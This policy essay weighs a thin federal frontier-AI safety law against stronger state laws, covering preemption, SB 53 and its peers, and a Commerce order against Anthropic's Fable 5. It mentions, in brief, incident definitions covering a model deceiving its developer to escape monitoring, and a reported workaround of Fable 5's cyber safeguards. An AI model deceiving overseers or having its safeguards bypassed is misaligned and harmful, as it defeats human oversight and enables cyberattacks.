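# Whether a Thin Federal AI Safety Baseline Helps or Replaces Stronger Accountability

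## The federal proposals, the state laws and the terms of the dispute

No U.S. federal statute sets general safety rules for the companies that train the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have written their own rules, and in 2026 members of Congress began drafting a national standard for the same small group of companies. The simplest version would require developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, and might add a limited outside review. Such a law would be a thin baseline, meaning that it places few duties on few companies. The dispute is over whether a thin baseline would add protection or replace something stronger.

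The stronger accountability that a federal baseline might replace could be an existing state law, a lawsuit, or a law that nobody has written yet. State laws and lawsuits can suffer legal displacement, in which a federal statute overrides the state rule or bars the claim as soon as it takes effect. An unwritten law can suffer political displacement, in which Congress passes something, the pressure to act eases, and the tougher bill never gets a vote. Political displacement is slower and much harder to observe.

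The dispute centres on the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, presents it as a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, had said that the sponsors' earlier draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

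### Floors, ceilings and the clauses around them

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The draft that Haworth attacked, for example, would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates AI model development.

The effect of federal preemption on stricter state laws depends on whether Congress sets a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. For example, New York and Illinois give a developer 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California gives 15 days, as did the House draft. If Congress enacted 15 days as a floor, the 72-hour laws would stand, but if it enacted 15 days as a ceiling, developers could take the full 15 days nationwide. One statute can set a floor on one subject and a ceiling on another, so whether a bill "preempts" state law can only be usefully answered for a specific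 subject.

Two other provisions are meant to limit the damage from preemption. A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force, and the one in the FRONTIER Act covers several kinds, including laws protecting minors. A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless Congress renews it. The House draft uses one to limit preemption to three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who writes AI bills, told an audience in Washington that "three years is a lifetime in AI," as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

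Most savings clauses in this field protect "generally applicable law", meaning law that does not single out AI, such as negligence or consumer protection. The scope of that phrase is not fully settled, because a jury that finds a company trained its model carelessly is applying ordinary negligence law but also setting something close to a rule about how to train models.

### What each mechanism can force a company to do

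When people call a law weak or strong, they are usually referring to its accountability mechanisms, the ways it holds a developer responsible for risk. These mechanisms differ in how much they can compel an unwilling company to do.

Disclosure rules require the least of companies. A company must publish a document, usually a safety plan or a description of a new model, but it chooses most of what the document promises. Lawmakers can strengthen the rule by requiring the company to follow its own plan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does this by obliging large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their frameworks. A company that breaks its commitments then violates the law, though commitments are still hard to break if they are vague.

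Incident reporting goes further because the company must tell a government office about a particular failure before a deadline. The company still has some control over what counts as an incident, since it is often the only party that saw what happened.

An audit forces the company to open its records to an outsider. Its value depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether the auditor judges the model's safety or only checks that the company followed its own plan. Some proposals would have the government license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to do the audits.

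The statutory caps on penalties are low relative to the size of the companies. California caps a penalty at $1 million per violation and counts a developer as "large" only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so the fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. Fines can accumulate, though, and a public finding of violation may hurt a company more than the fine.

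A lawsuit can cost a developer far more. An injured person can sue without waiting for an official to act, demand internal documents through the court, and seek damages in proportion to the harm. But the harm has to happen first, and the plaintiff must prove that the developer caused it.

The power to stop a release is in principle the strongest of these tools, because it can prevent a harm. But it works only if an official is willing to use it in time, so someone who distrusts the officials could reasonably rank lawsuits above it.

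The state laws rely mostly on disclosure, incident reports and capped penalties, and Illinois will later require audits. The FRONTIER Act would add audits nationwide and an emergency power to suspend a model, so it is less "thin" than some competing proposals. The authority it would take away from the states is a separate issue, because a bill can add substantial federal requirements and still remove important state powers.

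### What the states have enacted

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a broad regulatory scheme for the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener turned their recommendations into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", relying mainly on transparency to hold developers to account. So the first state law that a federal standard might displace is a fairly thin baseline.

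SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computational operations. This count of the arithmetic steps in training is a rough proxy for capability. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before releasing a new frontier model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. The heavier duties, including the framework, apply only to large developers above the revenue line. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

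The state laws and the federal bills define "catastrophic risk" narrowly and in similar terms. The FRONTIER Act's definition, which is typical, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that harms one teenager, or a hiring tool that discriminates against thousands of applicants, falls outside the definition. The frontier laws leave such harms to other statutes and the courts.

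New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's design but are stricter in places. Most of the entries below come from *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, in which the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, compares the three with the House draft.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key date | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Annual audits from 2028 |
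| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Ownership filings with a state agency | No | Yes | Yes |

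The three laws differ only modestly. A company that complies with the strictest entry in each row would satisfy all of them with one safety framework and one incident-reporting desk, which somewhat weakens the complaint about a patchwork, at least for these laws. It also weakens one version of the critics' case, because if a federal law copied these duties faithfully, the country would lose little that any state now requires, apart from the shorter deadlines, the higher fines and the Illinois audits. California has since passed two laws on auditors as well, SB 813 and AB 1405, both in 2026.

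The larger stake is what the states might do next. California's legislators wrote SB 53 as a first step. In the findings of *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), they anticipated that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". They also declared that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", a term from negligence law, so they evidently did not regard disclosure as sufficient. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Illinois added audits within a year. A federal floor would let states keep adding requirements, which a ceiling would prevent.

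State law can also weaken without a federal statute. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a version built around notices to consumers. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued over the original, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, Fiefia's bill HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Nobody can show that the letter alone caused the bill to fail. Still, a comparison between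 a federal baseline and strong state laws has to allow for the chance that the state laws never pass or do not last.

### Federal attempts since 2025

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the first serious federal attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. A clause in a budget bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law that restricted AI models or automated decisions. Its backers cut the term to five years to win votes, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the clause. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, gives part of the credit to Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who argued that Congress should not block the states until it had passed protections of its own, such as a children's online safety law. Because the clause offered no federal safety standard, the vote is weak evidence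 of how senators would treat preemption paired with a real one.

President Trump then pursued part of this goal without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the order relies on lawsuits and funding conditions. In it, Trump also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and on 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for one. The White House called on Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" while sparing general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and it opposed creating any new federal body to regulate AI. Blackburn, who had opposed the earlier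 effort in Congress, had meanwhile written her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It combined preemption with children's safety rules and an Energy Department programme to test advanced systems for severe risks.

In early June the White House set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could submit models for government review before release (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). On 4 June Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft took most of its duties from the state laws and added twice-yearly reviews by licensed IVOs. It would also have given a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests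 advanced models (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*).

The draft was weaker in some places than the state laws it copied. Its definition of a critical safety incident left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which those laws cover. It was broader in other places, since companies had to report incidents even if no actual harm had occurred. State legislators objected mainly to the preemption. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use the clause in court against many kinds of state measures.

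The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the preemption, according to a statement from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases. They introduced the resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. The new text put deception back into the definition of an incident. It also replaced the broad reference to laws on model development with a bar on new state obligations for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the frontier laws this clause is meant to reach.

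On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with what she calls "floor preemption". *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) explains that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Trahan has not released the full text, and the bill's effect will depend a good deal on who decides which law is more protective. For example, a state law that requires reports within 72 hours but no audit is stricter than the federal bill in one respect and laxer in another.

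Each of these proposals was more favorable to the states than the one before. The 2025 moratorium would have required the states to give up nearly everything in exchange for nothing. The June draft offered federal duties in exchange for a limited freeze, the July bill offered more duties for a smaller concession, and the November revision would leave stronger state laws alone. This is some evidence that refusing a weak offer can produce a better one, but it is not strong evidence, because none of these proposals has become law and other things changed over the same months, above all the balance of power in Congress.

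### Where matters stand in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. They will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, which makes further state laws more likely whatever Congress does.

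None of the federal bills described here has passed, and on 2 December Keith still reported an absence of comprehensive federal legislation. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still pending there in September. By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unless the House and Senate pass the bill before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Obernolte has not yet endorsed the November changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

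The new majorities cannot legislate alone. A filibustered bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, which means four Republicans if every Democrat votes for it. President Trump can also veto bills, and his framework would set a light standard that overrides burdensome state laws, which is close to the opposite of a demanding floor. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A floor with strong duties therefore has the votes to pass the House but no obvious way past a veto. The President supports a thin ceiling, but the majority is hostile to it. A compromise would probably have to trade some strength in the duties against some room for the states.

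Several members of Congress want to go well beyond disclosure and audits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban the release of superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push a bill that would require developers to keep a working way to shut their systems down. Trahan's second bill, the CLAIM Act, and a separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies responsible. A critic of a thin baseline fears it would crowd out proposals like these, though none of them is close to passage either.

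For now, the binding rules written specifically for frontier developers are state laws. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session, this time as a state senator. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January, two days before the present Congress ends.

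## The case for a narrow federal standard

Supporters of a thin baseline often defend it as better than nothing, which is easy to accept if "nothing" means no law at all. But a federal law also has to be compared with the laws states have now and the laws they would pass over the next few years if Congress left them alone. A bill can be better than no law and still be worse than those future state laws.

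Having no law at all is not a realistic option. Even the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues for a freeze only on new state AI laws, under which negligence, product liability, fraud and civil rights law would still apply to AI companies. Three states also have their own frontier laws. A federal law has to add something to those to be worth passing, and the FRONTIER Act arguably would, since it would extend audits to the whole country.

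The comparison with future state laws is the hardest to make, and Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks it is also the most important. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, supports a federal frontier law. But he expects that as the risks become harder to deny, states will pass laws from 2027 to 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. He considers losing those laws a much bigger drawback of preemption than losing the present ones.

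Both sides can make these comparisons unfairly. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, accuses two advocates of preemption of comparing the state patchwork with a coherent federal law, when Washington has almost no lasting AI law to offer. Critics of preemption can make the same mistake by comparing an actual federal bill, compromises included, with a state law that nobody has passed.

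### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that current state laws give protection worth 3 on some scale and that a thin federal law would give 4. If Congress does nothing, there is a probability p that the states will pass a stronger law worth 6, and otherwise they will stay at 3. The expected protection without a federal law is then 6p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 3p.

A federal ceiling fixes protection at 4, whatever the states would have done. It helps only if 4 is greater than 3 + 3p, which means p must be below 1/3.

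Under a federal floor, the states can still pass their stronger law, but the probability, q, may be lower because the federal law reduces the pressure to act. The expected protection is 6q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 2q. Suppose that p is 1/2, so that doing nothing is worth 4.5. The floor then helps as long as q stays above 1/4, which means it could reduce the states' chance of passing the stronger law by almost half and still be worth having.

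That margin depends on p. If p is below 1/3, a floor helps even if no state ever acts again. If p is 0.9, doing nothing is worth 5.7, and a floor helps only if q stays above 0.85. So people who are very confident in the states have reason to worry about political displacement even from a floor.

A temporary ceiling falls somewhere in between. The model statute in *Be It Enacted*, for example, would override state AI laws for three years, and its other provisions would stay in force after that. With p at 1/2, the country loses 0.5 a year for those three years. Afterwards the law acts as a floor, and if the states' chance returns at once to 1/2, the country gains 0.5 a year and breaks even at the end of the sixth year. This calculation gives a year of protection in 2027 the same weight as one in 2032, which someone who expects dangerous models soon would not accept.

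Nobody knows the real value of p, and the evidence is mixed. Bullock observes that state AI laws have so far been much easier to pass than federal ones, Illinois added audits within a year of SB 53, and Democrats have just gained full control of six more state governments. But Utah's bill failed, and Colorado retreated from its first AI law. The 1/3 threshold also comes from the invented scores and would change with different ones. Still, in the real dispute, a supporter of a ceiling has to believe that much stronger state laws are fairly unlikely, while a supporter of a floor can be unsure.

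### Federal capacity takes years to build

The positive case for a federal law starts with what the government may need to be able to do later. Bullock, who credits Anton Leicht, another writer on AI policy, with stressing the point, sets the argument out in steps:

1. AI might have extremely serious national security implications within the next ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, serious regulation will probably be necessary.
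3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do the regulating, because it has far more expertise and money than any state, and because no other body can realistically take charge of complex national security projects.
4. An agency cannot learn to do this in days or even months.
5. So Congress should start building the capacity now.

The argument does not require much confidence about AI, since someone who gives the first step a one in ten chance could still think the investment worthwhile. The June discussion draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, a tenth of the property damage threshold in the bill's definition of a catastrophe. The draft would also have moved CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate anyone, and put it in charge of the audit and transparency rules.

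People who disagree about preemption tend to agree that the federal government should address catastrophic AI risks. The International Center for Law & Economics would leave existential risk to Congress. Keith reported that Fiefia, the Utah legislator who opposes broad preemption, told the December panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg defends state experiments but wants a federal floor for existential safety, national security and cross-border harms.

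One objection is that Congress can build capacity without regulating anyone. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Andy Jung, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell that would write CAISI into law and have it help federal agencies develop voluntary best practices. Such a bill might be enough if the goal is expertise.

I think the better reply is about what kind of expertise an agency gets from which work.

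Bullock attributes the Commerce Department's skill at writing rules to decades of running regulatory programs. An agency that licenses auditors and reads incident reports would gain experience that a testing laboratory would not, so the capacity argument favors a law that imposes duties over a purely advisory one.

It is not a reason to stop California from enforcing its own law in the meantime. State laws would give a new federal office published frameworks and incident reports to learn from. At the same panel, Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. If his doubts are right, Congress should start building that capacity soon but hesitate to give those agencies sole authority before they are ready.

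### Minimum quality for safety plans

Federal rules could fix a weakness in SB 53. A developer complies if its published framework covers the topics the statute lists, however little it says about each. Bullock cites Elon Musk's xAI, whose framework describes its precautions only in cursory, general terms, although Musk often speaks publicly about the existential risks of superintelligence. Bullock calls the framework "barebones" and sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match the detail its competitors usually provide.

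The June draft would have let the Commerce Department regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks and model reports. For example, Commerce could have required every framework to name the test results that would lead the company to withhold a model. A company that left these out would have broken the law, even if it had written something under every heading.

Illinois's audit law has a similar gap. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but gives no agency explicit authority to determine what those are for AI. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, told the December panel that lawmakers still have to define what an AI audit would measure.

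States could close some of these gaps. New York's RAISE Act already gives the state's financial regulator some power to write rules. Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a New York agency could closely supervise California software companies. Those reasons apply much less to a California agency, since most of the relevant employees live there. California's legislature could amend SB 53 to let a state agency set minimum quality, although the state would still have to find qualified staff. The xAI example therefore shows a defect in SB 53 as written, but it is weaker evidence that state law could never do better.

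The other difficulty is that a power to set a minimum has little effect until someone uses it. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety. Commerce also has a poor record on AI deadlines. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 gave several agencies until 11 March to complete work against state AI laws. Jung found that by late June Commerce had still not published its evaluation of "onerous" laws, and the Federal Trade Commission had not issued its required policy statement. The President wanted that work done, so rules on the quality of safety plans, which industry would probably resist, could take even longer.

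A federal floor would leave California free to amend SB 53 while Commerce delayed. A federal ceiling on transparency rules would prevent such amendments, so xAI's framework could stay as thin as it is now until Commerce acted.

### Powers that a later administration could use

Supporters answer doubts about the present Commerce Department by noting that statutes outlast the officials who first apply them. Bullock argues that even if Commerce did little at first, the law would give the executive branch better legal authority to use once it had the political will.

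Political will can appear quickly. The Trump administration spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks. In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Within about two months, senior officials were considering mandatory licensing before release, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. Congress rarely moves that fast, so an administration that changes its mind will mostly have to rely on existing legal powers.

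But a later administration can use only the powers in the statute. The June draft let CAISI penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but it was unclear what would happen if the auditor found the developer's precautions inadequate. Bullock warns that courts have grown skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into vague wording. If Congress wants later administrations to have useful powers, it has to spell them out now, when the political will may be lacking.

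Preemption makes unused powers more dangerous. Suppose weak enforcement reduces the value of the federal law in the invented example from 4 to 2. Under a floor, state laws still provide 3, so the country is no worse off than before. Under a ceiling, protection falls to 2, which is a loss even if the states would never have passed anything stronger. The argument from later administrations therefore works well for a floor, but it works for a ceiling only if someone enforces the law reasonably soon.

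### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the federal government showed how it might act without a statute written for the purpose. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a publicly available model with safeguards meant to prevent its use for cyberattacks. It gave a more limited set of users Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

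At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

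*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) presents the two sides' very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the order only after Anthropic refused. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

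Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It also warned that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, new frontier releases would essentially stop.

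The legal basis was shaky as well. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a license to export something. Officials had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the authority plausible on its face but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted it too.

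The essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, from the Harvard Law Review, is more skeptical. Under the export rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the technology is "released" to that person. Someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The department might reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, but the rules do not treat sharing compiled software with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. Commerce also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied its order to foreigners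 from all countries. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

The controls lasted 18 days. Lutnick withdrew them on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. He said Commerce could reimpose them if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, DW reported. OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questioned how voluntary the administration's pre-release reviews were after the order against Anthropic.

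Supporters of legislation can reasonably point to this episode as the alternative to a statute. One letter, with no published standard or hearing, took away a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and negotiated commitments brought it back. Bullock thinks the lack of due process was a serious problem even if the order was justified. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process.

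However, a thin baseline would probably not have stopped officials from using export law. They wanted a model withdrawn, and a law that requires only safety plans and incident reports gives them no power to withdraw one. The Fable 5 order is therefore a better argument for an emergency power with standards and a procedure, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, than for a disclosure law. Even with that power, officials could keep using export controls unless Congress restricted that use or the new procedure offered them an advantage, such as orders that would hold up better in court.

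State law played little part in the dispute. No state was involved, and overriding SB 53 would not have given Anthropic a hearing or Commerce a clearer legal basis.

### One national rule or fifty

The main argument for overriding state laws is the cost of complying with many different ones. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that compliance costs are largely fixed, so they weigh most heavily on small firms. It cites a projection that the lack of a uniform federal privacy law costs the economy $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce writes that 65 percent of small businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. Schruers told the December panel that some requirements do conflict, because some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal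 information they could use to do it.

The largest figure in the debate comes from Schruers's organization, CCIA, which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), chief economist Trevor Wagener estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Six months earlier, he had estimated up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

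| | May 2025 estimate | November 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Assumed increase in adoption from preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Assumed effect of AI on the economy | 0.4 percentage points of growth a year | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 |
| Added federal tax revenue | Up to $204 billion | $561 billion |
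| Total | Up to $269 billion | About $600 billion |

The smaller component of the November estimate is $39 billion in savings on contracts. Wagener assumes that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive and that preemption would raise adoption among professional services firms by 20 percent. He multiplies the two to get a 3 percent gain, then applies it to the $1.3 trillion that the government would spend on those services over ten years.

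He offers no evidence for the 20 percent. The multiplication also works only if an additional 20 percent of all the workers start using AI. If half already used it and that share rose by 20 percent, to 60 percent, the gain would be 1.5 percent and the saving about $20 billion.

The tax component is much larger and much weaker. Wagener takes the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and adds this gain to the official GDP forecast. The gain grows to about $660 billion in 2035, and he assumes that the Treasury collects 17.3 percent of it, for a total of $561 billion over ten years. But Penn Wharton was estimating the effect of AI, and Wagener credits all of it to preemption, as if the economy would gain nothing from AI wherever state laws stayed in force. His own analysis contradicts this. It reports that workers who use AI are already 15 percent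 more productive, in a year when states enacted 131 AI laws.

A rough correction uses his own unsupported assumption that adoption would be 20 percent higher with preemption than without it. If the economic gain grew in proportion to adoption, preemption would account for one-sixth of the gain, and the added tax revenue would be about $94 billion over the decade instead of $561 billion.

The change between May and November also shows how much the total depends on method. The May version assumed a larger effect of AI on growth but did not carry each year's gain into the next, so its total was much smaller. Neither version subtracts the harms that state laws might prevent.

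CCIA estimated the savings from overriding every state law that targets AI, but the FRONTIER Act would override far less. A company that sells hiring software, for example, would still face the same state rules, so most of the claimed savings would not result from this bill.

The small-business argument does not apply to the frontier laws either, because their heavier duties apply only to large developers. Those companies must meet the most restrictive rule in force anywhere, but the three state laws are similar enough that a company can comply once for the whole country. The essay on the New York State Senate's website calls the cost of such regulation trivial for trillion-dollar companies and criticizes supporters of preemption for not even estimating it.

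Schruers worries that costs could rise if more states pass frontier laws with incompatible definitions. Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts as usual. This would remove much of the practical difference between states without lowering the standard. Weinberg would accept more variety, because states working in parallel can try ideas that a single regulator would miss. The Illinois audit requirement is a fair example of such an idea.

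Uniformity still has some value, and a federal floor does not guarantee it. But the cost argument supports a single rule, not necessarily a weak one, because a demanding federal ceiling would save companies the same duplication as a thin one. Schruers himself told the panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question was whether the country would have a harmonized approach.

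### Preemption as the price of a federal law

Congress could build federal expertise, set minimum standards for safety plans, leave powers for later administrations and replace improvised orders without overriding any state law. These aims keep appearing in the same bills as preemption largely for political reasons. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Trahan accepted preemption in June, and Obernolte accepted federal duties. If enough members will vote for the duties only in exchange for relief from state law, the other aims cannot pass without preemption.

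Bullock would consider it a very reasonable compromise for federal audit, transparency and reporting rules to replace the equivalent state rules and nothing more. But he judged the June draft harmful on balance because he read its preemption clause more broadly than that. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* reads the clause much more narrowly. It also argues that the White House's unpredictable blocking of model releases has left more room than ever for a deal in Congress.

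Even the narrow exchange would stop states from passing stronger audit or reporting laws later. It makes sense only if the federal duties could not pass without it and the states were unlikely to do much better on those subjects. The first condition has become less clear since November, when Trahan proposed keeping the duties and letting stronger state laws stand. But her party still needs Republican votes in the Senate and a president who will sign. Nobody on the December panel was confident of a comprehensive law within a year, so waiting for better terms could mean more months of orders like the one against Fable 5.

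A federal standard does not have to restrict the states equally on every subject. In *AI Federalism* (2025), Bullock argued that Congress cannot divide authority over AI between the federal government and the states in a single step. Congress could, for example, set one national form and deadline for incident reports, where the states already differ little and uniformity avoids duplicated work. It could set only minimum requirements for audits, because the states have barely begun to experiment with them.

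## When a federal standard overrides stronger state law

However Congress divides authority over AI, the wording of the preemption clause determines which state laws the federal statute overrides. A company that wants to escape a state rule will ask a court to hold that the clause covers that rule, and the court may read the clause more broadly or more narrowly than its sponsors expected. The federal proposals of 2026 use four different formulas, and a state law that is overridden under one can survive under another.

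### Floors and ceilings are not mirror images

The law professor William Buzbee argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that a federal ceiling concentrates decisions in a way that a federal floor does not. A floor sets the minimum level of protection and leaves every state's legislature, agencies and courts free to add more, while a ceiling prevents them from doing so. Under a ceiling, no other institution can correct a federal choice that is poor or goes out of date. A ceiling also raises the stakes of lobbying in Washington, because a single victory there binds every state.

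A federal standard can become outdated. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it. If a model trained just below the threshold proved dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law before any federal duty applied. If the federal standard were a floor that states could exceed, a state could act in the meantime.

Buzbee's argument is most persuasive if too little protection is a worse mistake than too much. Supporters of preemption can reply that a bad California rule would burden people in other states, who cannot vote out California's legislators. Bullock partly agrees. He thinks the federal government would ideally do most of the regulating of frontier development, and that premature state rules can also become entrenched. The reply is weaker because the current state laws are not expensive for companies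 of this size to obey.

### Four ways to write the clause

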